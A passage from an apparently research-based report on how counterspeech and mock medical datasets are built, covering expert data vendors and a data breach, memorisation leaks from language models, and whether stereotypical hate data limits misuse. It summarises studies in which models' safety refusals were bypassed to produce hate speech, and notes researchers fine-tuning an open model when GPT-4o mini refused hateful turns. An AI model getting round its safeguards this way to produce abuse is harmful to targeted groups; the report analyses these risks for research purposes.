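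The researchers tried to stay as close as possible to real conditions, but they do not report comparing the recordings with real consultations. Their test of note-writing programs provides a little indirect evidence. They scored each program's notes from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with the clinicians' notes. A program fine-tuned on 8,000 real consultations scored 0.31, while the others, including one that picked 15 random sentences, scored between 0.17 and 0.21. Training on real consultations therefore helped somewhat with the mock ones. But the other programs had no training on consultations, so the result does not show how realistic the mock ones were.

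This experiment also shows a limit of staged data. The company used mock consultations as a public test but trained its best program on about 140 times as many real consultations, which it kept private. Staging thousands of consultations with doctors and actors would have been very expensive.

Small staged collections can stay useful for a long time. *PriMock57* and another collection of 207 doctor–patient conversations are the main sources for SIMORD, a dataset described in *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025). Medically trained annotators read the conversations and listed the prescriptions, scans, laboratory tests and follow-up appointments that a doctor would have ordered. The researchers left out a much larger machine-written collection because many of its dialogues were poor.

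The actors in *PriMock57* did not reveal their own medical history, but the public recordings contain their voices. A listener who knows an actor or clinician might recognise them, which could not happen with *CONAN*'s short written replies. Participants could withdraw at any time. In *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021), which also used 57 mock consultations, Babylon employees played the patients. They signed a form that explained the study and the intended use of the data, and could withdraw their consent at any point. This arrangement is more explicit than the one Chung and colleagues describe, although employees may find it hard to refuse their employer.

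### Experts hired by AI companies

AI companies now buy expert-written text on a much larger scale. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data for customers that have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (ifeng, 2026) reports Mercor's claim that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

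ifeng describes the experience of Katya, a writer who asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation. After an on-camera interview with an AI program, she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people who were inventing questions that a chatbot user might ask. They wrote an ideal answer to each one and a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. A single task took several hours, compared with eight minutes for a *CONAN* reply.

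Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for, so she could agree to the work but not to any particular use of it. An NGO operator at least knew that the replies were meant to help fight hate speech.

Hiring experts can also create new privacy risks, as Mercor's case shows. In March 2026, attackers reached its systems through malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. The group published samples that appeared to include two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

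Mercor later confirmed part of this. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter addressed to a "Valued Expert", acknowledged that the attacker had downloaded personal information and offered two years of free credit monitoring. In a public statement the same day, Mercor (2026) said that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that the company had found no evidence of fraudulent use. One lawsuit alleges that the breach affected more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. That would be about 0.8% of five million, so both descriptions could be accurate.

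What the attackers took is less certain. At least seven class-action lawsuits followed within weeks, alleging that the breach exposed recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Mercor said it "strongly disputes the speculative claims", The Jerusalem Post reported.

The personal information came from the company's own systems, and the confirmed facts do not show that anyone identified an expert from their writing. A company that interviews, vets and monitors its writers can leak far more personal information than researchers who ask for an age group on an anonymous form.

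The experts' work can leak as well. Scale AI, another supplier of training data, managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider found thousands of pages of instructions, training data and other project material in 85 such documents, some marked confidential, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Unconfirmed reports suggested that Mercor's attackers had also obtained customers' datasets. Mercor says the effect on customer information was "very limited", because many customers use their own platforms. *CONAN* avoids this problem because everything in it was meant to be published.

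Hiring experts does not guarantee that a dataset contains only text they invented. One of the lawsuits against Mercor alleges that its customers' models were trained on material that may belong to other people. The claim is unproven, but a professional writing a realistic example could easily paste in part of a report or email from a previous job, including the names of clients and colleagues. Other work involves real users' text. On her next Mercor project, Katya graded conversations between a chatbot and what appeared to be real people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

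## Do real people's words return when a language model drafts the corpus?

NGO staff would need about 670 hours to write 5,000 replies at eight minutes each. Few people are trained to do this, and researchers have difficulty reaching agreements with the organisations that employ them, as Tekiroğlu and colleagues noted in 2020. Builders of counterspeech datasets have therefore used language models to write drafts, which people then only have to judge and correct.

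Drafting the corpus with a language model saves a lot of time. The argument for invented examples is that they keep real users' posts out of the training data, but the models that draft them learned to write from text by real people.

### The author-reviewer loop

Tekiroğlu and colleagues proposed having a language model draft pairs of hateful messages and replies. Reviewers would discard the unusable drafts, and an NGO operator would approve, correct or reject the rest. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 5,366 English pairs from *CONAN* and used it to generate the 2,700 new pairs mentioned earlier.

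They then compared several ways of filtering these drafts. Operators could review them all, a classifier could remove the worst, or two non-experts could first score each draft from 0 (unsuitable) to 3 (extremely good). Five operators judged 80 pairs each. The table gives the time needed for each usable pair, and its first row uses figures from the original *CONAN* sessions.

| Method | Expert time (seconds) | Non-expert time (seconds) | Drafts that experts kept | Repetition rate |
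|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write unaided | 480 | – | – | 2.72 |
| Experts review every draft | 76 | – | 45% | 3.56 |
| Non-experts remove drafts with any score of 0 | 72 | 215 | 54% | 4.31 |
| A classifier filters the drafts | 68 | – | 63% | 4.48 |
| Non-experts pass only drafts with two scores of 2 or more | 49 | 703 | 72% | 5.70 |

Working from a draft cut expert time by 84%, even without a filter. The strictest filter saved experts another 27 seconds per pair but took almost 12 minutes of non-experts' time, so the total time per pair was longer than an expert would have needed to write one from scratch. The filter also made the collection more repetitive, because bland drafts passed more often than specific ones. Two reviewers can easily agree that "This is not true" is an acceptable reply.

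### Retraining the model on accepted drafts

Fanton and colleagues turned this into a cycle. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the 880 pairs that 20 NGO experts had written over about a month. The model drafted new pairs, and reviewers went through them until they had about 500 usable ones. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 on all the pairs collected so far and began again. Four rounds brought the total to 3,000 pairs.

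The reviewers were three student interns who worked on the project for 18 weeks. They first trained for two weeks, reading NGO guidelines, all the experts' pairs and 100 pairs that an expert had corrected, and then practised with an NGO operator. They also had to check facts. In one draft, GPT-2 wrote that hate crimes were "down to 28 percent, since 2014", but the corrected version says that hate crimes against queer people had almost doubled.

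From the first round to the fourth, the share of the model's drafts that reviewers accepted unedited rose from 1.5% to 10.9%, and the share they accepted after editing rose from 35.8% to 50.1%. But the accepted pairs also became more repetitive, added less new vocabulary each round, and increasingly concerned the same few target groups. The pairs accepted unedited were shorter than the rest and often used stock replies, such as "you cannot say this about an entire religion". Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from bland replies, which give reviewers little to correct.

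To restore variety, the researchers collected the last 2,000 pairs from four modified versions of the model, 500 from each. The first version learned to write about a specified target group. The second received prompts from a dataset that summarises the prejudices implied in real social media posts. For the third, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 128,178 pairs of opposing arguments from Kialo, a debate website. The fourth combined all three methods. All four versions were less repetitive than the previous round, and the Kialo version was the least repetitive.

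The arguments on Kialo, a debate site, come from real users. The finished dataset does not include them, but two of the models used to draft it were fine-tuned on real people's writing, and those two produced 1,000 of its 5,000 pairs. Real users' text therefore entered the project through fine-tuning as well as through the base model, although public arguments are less sensitive than private messages or personal posts.

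### From pairs to whole dialogues

Online arguments usually continue after the first reply, so the same research group next built DIALOCONAN, a dataset of invented dialogues described in *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering*. Two NGO operators with more than ten years' experience wrote 222 dialogues of four, six or eight messages. Despite their experience, they found it frustrating to keep writing the same hateful content.

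The researchers tested 19 ways of producing more dialogues, and three interns with similar training edited the results. Seven methods joined existing pairs from the dataset by Fanton and colleagues into longer exchanges. Six used paraphrasing software to reword the replies in existing dialogues. In the other six, fine-tuned language models wrote whole dialogues.

Joining existing pairs took the least correction, with about 18 edits per 100 words, compared with 36 for paraphrasing and 45 for dialogues written by the models. The interns deleted 41% of the messages in the model-written dialogues and 12% of those in the joined ones. The finished dataset has 3,059 dialogues with 16,625 messages. A senior NGO expert read a random sample and approved all of it.

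### How CATCH-ME was made

For *CATCH-ME*, Bonaldi and colleagues used professional reviewers throughout. Eleven fact-checkers and twelve NGO operators from Poland, Italy, Malta and Spain worked on the dataset over 18 months, producing 2,015 dialogues with 12,298 messages in English, Italian, Maltese, Polish and Spanish. In each dialogue, an invented person spreads hate and misinformation about one of seven groups, and a second person answers. The answers draw on at least one published fact-checking article, and the experts marked the passages that supported each reply.

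The experts wrote some dialogues on their own. In the pre-compiled method, GPT-4o mini drafted a whole dialogue from an article and an expert corrected it. In the interactive method, a model suggested several versions of each message in turn, and the expert chose one, edited it or wrote a new one.

GPT-4o mini was unsuitable for the interactive method because it often refused to write a standalone hateful message, although it would write one as part of a complete dialogue. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on dialogues they had already collected, some of which GPT-4o mini had drafted.

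| | Manual | Interactive | Pre-compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the drafts | none | fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini |
| Time per message (seconds) | 236 | 165 | 96 |
| Edits per 100 words | – | 42 | 31 |
| Repetition rate before editing | – | 10.3 | 4.8 |
| Repetition rate after editing | 2.5 | 7.9 | 4.3 |

At these rates, a dialogue of six messages takes about 24 minutes to write by hand, 17 minutes with the interactive method and 10 minutes with the pre-compiled one. The interactive method was slower and more repetitive than the pre-compiled one, so it had little advantage here. Bonaldi and colleagues suggest that a model plans better when it writes a whole dialogue at once, but the two methods also used different models, which could explain part of the difference. The average time per message also ranged from 68 seconds in Italian to 286 in English, so each method's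 times may partly reflect the languages it was used for.

Even after editing, neither kind of draft was nearly as varied as the experts' own writing. A draft seems to influence an expert's word choice even when the expert is free to change every word.

A fourth method produced 1,037 dialogues, about half of the dataset. Finished English dialogues were machine-translated into the other languages, and experts corrected the results. The translations were so poor that the experts made more than one edit per word on average.

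### Real users' text in the base model

None of these teams copied conversations from a social network into its dataset, but the models that wrote the drafts had all been trained on other text. GPT-2 was trained on web pages. DialoGPT, one of the models that wrote dialogues for DIALOCONAN, was trained on Reddit conversations, the kind of text that builders of invented datasets try to avoid. Current models such as GPT-4o mini have been trained on far more text.

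Real users' text remains in the base model even when experts write every word of the dataset. If a language model drafts the text instead, it could also copy sentences it has memorised into the dataset, where anyone can read them and other models can learn them.

The base model adds material of its own. Fanton and colleagues counted the words in each round that had not appeared in any earlier version of their dataset, and GPT-2 introduced more of them than the reviewers did. In the first four rounds, GPT-2 had been fine-tuned only on those earlier versions, so it must have learned nearly all of the new words from the web pages it was pretrained on. The researchers wanted new vocabulary, and a new word alone does not quote anyone. The privacy question is whether whole sentences or personal details also come through.

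### How often models repeat the web in ordinary use

The extraction experiments described earlier used prompts designed to draw out memorised text. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead gave chatbots ordinary tasks, such as writing a story, a film review or a tutorial. They compared the output with ten terabytes of web text and counted every string of at least 50 characters that appeared there word for word.

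Such strings made up between 7% and 15% of the output, depending on the model. One of the models was the version of GPT-4o mini that drafted the *CATCH-ME* dialogues, run with the same randomness setting. Texts that people wrote for comparable tasks usually contained no such strings.

Some of the matches were common phrases that a model could produce by chance, but memorisation also played a part. When the models wrote news articles about events that happened before their training data ended, almost twice as much of the text matched the web as when they wrote about later events.

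An invented dialogue probably contains less copied text than these averages suggest, since explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing. Only about 2.5% of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% one of 1,000. But 100 characters is about 17 words, which is more than enough to find the source by searching for the text. If drafts of counterspeech dialogues had the same rate, roughly one in forty would contain a string that leads to an existing web page.

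The study by Aerni and colleagues is good evidence that models repeat web text without being asked to. But the researchers did not measure how much of the matching text was personal, so it might come from encyclopedia entries or news reports rather than private individuals' posts.

*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) ran an automatic detector on text that models had generated to serve as datasets, and the detector flagged personal details in 0.5% to 1.2% of the samples. Newer models such as GPT-4o mini produced fewer of them than older ones such as GPT-2. At these rates, a dataset of 5,000 pairs would contain between 25 and 60 with an apparent personal detail. Many of these details may belong to nobody, since a model can make up a name or an address, and the paper does not assume that they are real leaks. The generators also worked from private text, so a real detail could have come from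 that text and not from the base model.

The least studied part of the problem is how much text leaks from a generator's original training data. *SynBench* (2025), a set of tests for synthetic text with formal privacy guarantees, notes that those guarantees do not cover that data and calls the extent of this leakage "largely unknown". It does report indirect evidence that the original training affects the output, since classifiers trained on synthetic text worked up to 3.4% better when more of the supposedly private examples had been in the generator's original training data.

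### What a generated dataset reveals about its sources

Synthetic text can reveal its sources even if it does not quote them. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on film reviews or news items, some of which they had planted and repeated. They then had the model generate a new dataset of the same kind and tried to tell, from the generated texts alone, whether a particular planted record had been in the fine-tuning data.

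Researchers tested whether a planted record had been in a model's training data by examining only the text the model generated. They counted short word sequences in that text and used the counts to estimate how probable the record was. If it was more probable than in datasets from comparable models, it had probably been in the training data. The test had an AUC of 0.71 for the film reviews and 0.66 for the news items, which is clearly better than chance but much weaker than a test on the model itself. A record had to appear eight times as often in the training data for the generated text to expose it as much as the model did.

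For most counterspeech datasets, this leak would do little harm. The fine-tuning data consists mainly of pairs that the builders publish anyway, so a test showing that a pair was in it harms no one. A leak from the web pages used to train the base model could do more harm, but each post is such a small part of that data that its trace in the drafts is probably much weaker than in this experiment.

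Researchers can also train other models on the drafts, as Bonaldi and colleagues did when they fine-tuned Llama partly on text by GPT-4o mini. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) argues that if a model can recite its training data, any model trained on its output is exposed to that data too. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much data is exposed, which could be anything from one sentence to thousands.

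Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how much memorised text passes from one model to another. They fine-tuned a large model on a million web passages, then trained a smaller one to match the large model's word probabilities on the same passages. The large model had memorised 1,955 passages that an ordinary small model had not. The small model trained to match it memorised only 18 of these, or 0.9%.

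Builders of a machine-drafted corpus train on the text a model writes, not on its probabilities. Borkar and colleagues found that training on the text is riskier, with 2.7 times as many of the large model's own memorised passages carried over. If that ratio applies to the 18 passages, the count would be about 49, or 2.5%. The small models also had an advantage that a counterspeech model would not have, because their training used the passages that the researchers later tested.

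*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) is less reassuring. It found that the smaller models kept a "non-trivial number" of the tokens that the larger ones had memorised. For 11.35% of the passages, both models memorised the same number of tokens. That figure may include passages from which both memorised very few tokens, so it does not necessarily contradict the low rates that Borkar and colleagues found.

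These studies all test what a model carries over from its own training. Giving a model real posts to reword carries a much more obvious risk. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) shows this with invented medical records. When the researchers asked for a paraphrase that preserved every medical fact, the new version of one record still included the patient's name, date of birth, address and unique medication. When they asked the model to replace anything distinctive, it changed all four. A paraphrase can therefore keep personal details unless the prompt asks the model to remove them.

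### Whether short texts and human review are enough

Defenders of machine drafting can reply that counterspeech is short and general, and that people read every draft before it enters the dataset. The messages in DIALOCONAN average about 20 words, which leaves little room for details of someone's life. For *CATCH-ME*, Bonaldi and colleagues also rejected fact-checking articles about a specific person, such as a politician or a celebrity, so there was rarely a reason to name anyone in the drafts.

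Experiments by Meeus and colleagues support the point about general text. The model memorised unusual records most strongly, but these were the least likely to affect the text it generated because they did not fit the prompts. For example, a model that has memorised Tomas's phone number is unlikely to write it in a reply about secularism.

The same researchers found an exception in records with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending, which left clearer traces than records that were ordinary or unusual throughout. Some forum posts have this shape. A post might begin with a common complaint about migrants and then tell a story about a particular neighbour. A model that starts a hateful message with the same complaint could go on to repeat the story.

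A careful reviewer would probably notice the neighbour and would certainly notice a phone number. A copied sentence that looks ordinary is harder to catch, because nothing in it shows that a real person once posted it. Fanton and colleagues told their reviewers to correct imperfect pairs, discard replies that were irrelevant or broke the NGO guidelines, and check facts and statistics. A reviewer could follow all of these instructions and still approve a sentence copied from a forum.

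Editing also breaks up copied strings, but unevenly. In *CATCH-ME*, experts made about 56 edits per 100 words in Polish and only 11 in Spanish. Across the four rounds that Fanton and colleagues ran, the share of accepted pairs that entered the dataset exactly as GPT-2 had written them rose from 4% in the first round to about 18% in the last. Each accepted pair became training data for every later round, so if a real user's sentence got past the reviewers early on, the next models were trained to reproduce it.

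These counterspeech papers measure editing effort, time, repetition and novelty, which is how far new pairs differ from those already collected. These measures were not designed to detect copying from the web. A sentence the model copied from a forum would even improve the novelty score, because it would not resemble anything in the dataset.

A fairly simple direct test would be to search the drafts for long matches in a large collection of web text, as Aerni and colleagues did, and repeat the search after editing. The first search would show how much existing text the model had repeated, and the second how much of it the reviewers had removed. The evidence so far suggests that a machine-drafted counterspeech dataset is unlikely to expose an identifiable person, but it does not justify the claim, made for DIALOCONAN, that such a dataset poses no threat to personal privacy.

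### How much of the text is still the experts' own

"Expert-written" fits some of these datasets much better than others. NGO experts wrote only about 18% of the pairs in the dataset by Fanton and colleagues, and the paper puts "experts" in quotation marks when describing what the interns became after two weeks of training.

The experts' share is even smaller in DIALOCONAN, where two operators wrote 222 of the 3,059 dialogues. Many of the others consist of pairs from the earlier dataset, so a single dialogue may combine a reply by an NGO expert, a reply by GPT-2 and changes by two groups of interns. The paper acknowledges that the result may not match what skilled operators would have written on their own.

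Professional fact-checkers and NGO operators reviewed all of *CATCH-ME*, which gives it a better claim to their authority, but they wrote only the manual dialogues from scratch. Bonaldi and colleagues accurately call the dataset "expert-curated".

A trained reviewer may ensure the quality of the replies almost as well as an expert author, since either can reject an insult or a false statistic. The privacy argument depends more on who composed the sentences, because an NGO operator who writes a reply knows roughly where it came from, while a reviewer who approves a model's draft knows only that it reads well.

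## Does keeping the hate speech stereotypical prevent misuse?

Every counterspeech pair contains a hateful message and a reply, whoever wrote them. A model trained on whole pairs learns to write both, and someone could use it to harass a group or flood a discussion with abuse. In 2022 Tekiroğlu and colleagues argued that the hate speech in their data was so limited that it nearly ruled out such misuse.

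Their claim holds only if a model trained only on commonplace hate speech writes only commonplace hate speech, and if withholding the trained models stops other people from making their own. They tested neither assumption. The precaution also matters only if people who want hate speech have no better source of it.

### How a reply generator learns to write hate

GPT-2 is trained on both halves of each pair, the hateful message and the reply, in the same way. Because its training text was a sequence of these pairs, it is likely to follow a finished reply with a new hateful message.

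When Tekiroğlu and colleagues used this to collect new pairs in 2020, annotators discarded about 5% of them because the hateful message was malformed, while in 62% at least one annotator found the reply unsuitable. The standard was stricter for replies, which had to answer the message properly, whereas messages only had to be well formed. Still, the model seems to have had little difficulty generating the hateful messages.

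Fanton and colleagues repeatedly retrained GPT-2 on its own corrected drafts. In the first round, reviewers made about 40 edits per 100 words in the hateful messages they accepted and 53 in the replies. By the fourth round, these figures had fallen to 19 and 31. The researchers attribute the low figure for hateful messages to the growing number of stereotypical ones. Training on a narrow range of hate may therefore make a model better at writing that kind of hate, even if it can write little else.

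### What the builders do to limit misuse

The main safeguard is that the data combines a few stereotypical hateful statements with many different replies. A model trained on it should therefore generate varied replies but predictable hate speech.

The builders also end dialogues with counterspeech, which helps anyone who reads a whole dialogue because every false claim gets an answer. But this rule affects only the order of the messages. Half of the messages that Bonaldi and colleagues collected for *CATCH-ME* are hateful, and a person who wants only those can ignore the rest.

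The 2022 team also restricted the release of its models. It withheld GPT-2 and DialoGPT, which can generate new pairs of hateful messages and replies, and offered only the other three (BART, T5 and a version of BERT). Those three are trained to reply to a hateful message, not to write one. Researchers had to request them, which gave the team a record of who was using them.

This restriction had a modest downside, since BART's replies were much more repetitive than GPT-2's, with a repetition rate of 20.7 compared with 7.7. But the trained annotators were willing to use 84% of BART's replies and 80% of GPT-2's, so an NGO that received only BART would still have had a useful tool.

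### Does narrow training data keep the output narrow?

The best evidence for the stereotypical design comes from the dataset by Fanton and colleagues, which the 2022 team used. The table shows the repetition rate of each batch of pairs after review. The first four rows are successive rounds, and the last four are batches from modified models that the researchers used to restore variety.

| Batch | Hateful messages | Replies |
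|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Round 2 | 9.5 | 3.7 |
| Round 3 | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| Round 4 | 15.6 | 5.7 |
| Model told which group to write about | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| Prompts based on social media prejudices | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Extra training on debates | 10.5 | 4.1 |
| All three changes | 11.4 | 4.4 |

In every batch, the hateful messages were at least twice as repetitive as the replies. Their novelty compared with all earlier hateful messages, on a scale where 1 means entirely new wording, fell from 0.76 in the first round to 0.46 in the fourth, while the replies' novelty fell only from 0.81 to 0.74. So a model that starts from stereotypical hate tends to keep producing similar messages.

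But the last four rows show that this can easily change. Telling the model which group to write about added no new hateful text to its training data, yet the repetition rate of the hateful messages fell from 15.6 to 10.7. Much of the repetition in the fourth round probably came from the subject matter, since more than half of the pairs were about Muslims. The researchers had deliberately started from commonplace statements, but they treated the loss of variety as a flaw in the data, not as protection against misuse.

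The model could also write about groups that were missing from its training pairs, so the fine-tuning data does not set the limits of what it can write. Besides the "muggleborns", Fanton and colleagues mention combined targets such as black women. They give examples but no count, so it is unclear how often this happened.

A more basic problem is that the repetition rate measures variety, but abuse does not need to be varied to cause harm. Someone who sends the same insult to a hundred people has harmed all of them. Variety matters more to someone who wants to evade automatic filters or pose as many different users.

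Keeping the hate speech stereotypical probably helps most by making it easier for filters to catch. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested hate speech classifiers, general language models and specialised safety models on explicit hate and on hostile arguments that sound reasonable. Performance fell consistently as the hostility became subtler. A platform is therefore more likely to catch the crude statements that a counterspeech model has learned to write than subtler hostility. This reduces the reach of the abuse on moderated platforms, but it does not prevent someone from generating it.

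### Does withholding the models stop others from making them?

The 2022 release policy covered the trained models, but anyone could already download the dataset used to train them, as well as GPT-2. A person with both could train the kind of model the team had withheld, without much equipment. For the 2020 study, Tekiroğlu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a single consumer graphics card.

The models that the team did offer wrote only replies because the researchers had trained them to, not because the models were inherently safe. Later in 2022, members of the same group trained T5, one of the three models on offer, to write only the hater's messages, as they report in *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering*. A second T5 model replied, and their exchanges served as drafts for DIALOCONAN.

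Reviewers deleted 85% of the two models' messages when the models had trained on only 222 dialogues, and still deleted 39% when they had trained on more. The reviewers also found the T5 dialogues vague and stereotypical, which fits the idea that limited training data limits the hate speech a model can produce. But these models were small and are now old, and the *CATCH-ME* team later fine-tuned an open model that could write the hater's turns.

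The group's policy also changed between its two 2022 papers. In the DIALOCONAN paper, the researchers said they would release the dialogues for research, along with the code and models that generated them, and they made no exception for the model that wrote only hate. *CATCH-ME* is also available for download. In its ethics statement, the researchers ask people not to train systems that generate or amplify hateful content, but they have no practical way to enforce this once someone has a copy.

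Requiring people to request a model still discourages casual misuse and gives researchers someone to contact if a problem arises. The requirement would protect more if it also covered the hateful half of the data. Builders could publish the replies and give the hateful messages only to people who identify themselves, although this would make it harder for other researchers to check and extend the work.

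None of the counterspeech papers reports that anyone has used its data or models to produce abuse. This is weak evidence of safety, because researchers who publish a dataset for download seldom learn what people do with it.

### Easier ways to obtain hate speech

Anyone who wants hateful text can copy it from a social network or from public research collections. Su and colleagues gathered 265,959 hate-related posts and comments from six such collections, about 53 times the number of pairs in Fanton and colleagues' dataset. Real users wrote these posts, so a model trained on them would learn more current and varied abuse than one trained on invented stereotypes.

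Ready-made language models are another source of hate speech. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2025 study by Xinyue Shen and colleagues, sending nine models requests about 34 identity groups, half for negative statements and half for positive or neutral ones. They sent each request both plainly and in forms meant to get around the model's safeguards. The table shows how many hateful texts each model produced in 1,836 attempts, with the 2025 counts where available.

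| Model | Can users download it? | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Yes | – | 1,253 |
| Vicuna | Yes | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | Yes | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly 2 | Yes | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | Yes | 310 | 742 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | No | 312 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | No | – | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | Yes | – | 0 |

The plain requests alone produced 734 hateful texts in 5,508 attempts, with no need to fine-tune these models or get around their safeguards.

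The 2026 counts are probably somewhat too high, because another language model did most of the labelling. When people checked a sample, about a fifth of the texts it had labelled hateful were not. Differences in labelling may also explain part of the rise for the four older downloadable models, since the researchers used the same versions as in 2025. But these errors are too small to change the main finding that several models anyone can download wrote hundreds of hateful texts each.

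The zeros show that safeguards can work. OpenAI had evidently closed the gaps that the 2025 study found in GPT-4. But the researchers tried only two ways around the safeguards, both from the earlier study, so these models may still be able to write hate speech. Safeguards are also less secure in a downloadable model such as GPT-OSS, because users can modify their own copy. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* reports that researchers could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular downloadable models they tested.

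The nine models are all small or old by the standards of late 2026. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 models, including some larger ones, for *The Safety Divide*, published in December 2025. Researchers posed as malicious users and asked for antisemitic and dangerous content, such as arguments that the Holocaust did not happen. They then scored each model on how well it refused or evaded the requests. The Forward reported that Microsoft's Phi-4 did best among the downloadable models, with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma 3 did worst, with 57. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 94, but its newer GPT-5 scored 75, below Phi-4, so newer or closed models are not always more resistant.

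The ADL held more than 25,000 chats with six leading models between August and October 2025. It found gaps in how all six handled antisemitic and extremist content, according to JNS. Grok ranked worst, Tom's Guide reported. The test was broader than the one by Becker and colleagues and included tasks such as summarising documents and recognising images, so a gap does not necessarily mean that a model wrote hate speech.

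*Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (Swindle, 2025) reports that groups monitoring antisemitism and terrorism found that language models had become common tools among online extremists who call for the genocide of Jews.

All this makes the counterspeech datasets less dangerous to publish. A person who can get hundreds of hateful texts by asking a free model gains little by training an old model on 5,000 stereotypical examples. But this argument would hold even if the hate speech in the datasets weren't stereotypical. If misuse of these datasets is rare, the most likely reason is that hate speech is easier to get elsewhere.

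The argument was already fairly strong in 2022, when Kilcher released GPT-4chan. It could weaken if the makers of downloadable models found safeguards that users could not remove, because a small dataset of hateful messages would then be more useful to a misuser. Copies of the older models would remain in circulation, however, so the change would be slow.

### Datasets that contain subtle hate on purpose

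Researchers who build hate speech detectors often want the varied and subtle hate that counterspeech builders avoid. The best-known example is ToxiGen, a 2022 dataset for which Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to write about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. They wanted to cover subtle hate on a larger scale and for more groups than earlier hand-labelled datasets had (*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, 2025).

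The toxic statements in ToxiGen avoid slurs and are polite on the surface. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a statement that most members of a group are poor because they do not value education. This is as stereotypical as anything in a counterspeech dataset, but much less explicit. People who build counterspeech datasets tend to treat "stereotypical" and "explicit" as a single safeguard. But it is the explicit wording that makes a message easy for a filter to catch, and a familiar prejudice can easily be expressed without it.

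Researchers still use ToxiGen to test defences. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) uses 20,000 hateful and 20,000 harmless statements from it to check the moderation filters of the streaming platform Twitch. *When to Invoke* (2026) uses it together with Latent Hatred, a collection of 22,056 tweets from the accounts of American extremist groups. Of these, 6,346 express hate indirectly, each with a plain statement of what it implies. Because its tweets are real, Latent Hatred has the realism that invented datasets lack, but also the privacy problems of any collection of real posts.

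SoftHateBench, a dataset by Su and colleagues, is a newer and more deliberate attempt. Like ToxiGen, it is public. It contains 4,745 hostile arguments about 28 groups. The arguments all avoid slurs and threats and appeal to shared values such as public safety or tradition. The researchers justify the dataset by arguing that moderation systems rely too much on offensive words and that no existing test measured this weakness systematically.

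Platforms cannot fix weaknesses in their filters that nobody has measured, which is a good reason to create such material but a weaker reason to let anyone download it. The 4,745 arguments that reveal gaps in a filter could also help someone get past it, and a team could instead share them with platforms and researchers on request. Public release, however, makes it easier for outsiders to test a company's filters without its cooperation, as the Twitch study did.

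SoftHateBench also weakens the case for keeping the hate speech stereotypical. Su and colleagues used language models to turn explicit hateful statements into subtle arguments for the same conclusion, so crude training examples do not guarantee that the abuse someone eventually posts will be crude. The process took considerable expertise, and they found that simply asking a model for such arguments worked badly because of its safety training. Most people who post abuse would not go to that trouble, but an organised campaign might.

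### Can repeating stereotypes do harm of its own?

Stereotypical hate speech may be more readily believed than original hate speech, although counterspeech builders choose it because it seems less dangerous. Su and colleagues suggest that readers examine wording that matches a stereotype less critically because it fits what they already believe. They base this on a linguistic theory of how people weigh the benefit of a message against the effort of understanding it, and did not test it on readers.

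The amount of harm depends on who sees the statements. A tool that suggests replies to NGO staff shows them only the counterspeech, so the invented hate would normally stay in the dataset. The people who write and check it are the most exposed, so the 2022 team limited how long its annotators worked each day. Keeping the hate stereotypical did not protect DIALOCONAN's writers, who found the repetition frustrating.

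Stereotypes can also reach the public through the replies. In one example from Fanton and colleagues, GPT-2 generated a reply to the claim that every Muslim is a potential terrorist. The reply expressed a preference for calling Muslims "people", which a reviewer extended to "people, not potential terrorists". The edited reply rejects the accusation more directly but also repeats it to everyone who reads the exchange. None of these counterspeech papers measures whether such a reply improves or worsens readers' opinion of the group.

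If a model did reproduce the hate speech in its training data, the harm would fall unevenly. In the finished dataset by Fanton and colleagues, 1,335 of the 5,003 pairs concern Muslims and only 220 concern disabled people. A model trained on it is therefore given about six times as many examples of hate speech against Muslims as against disabled people.

### How researchers could test the claim

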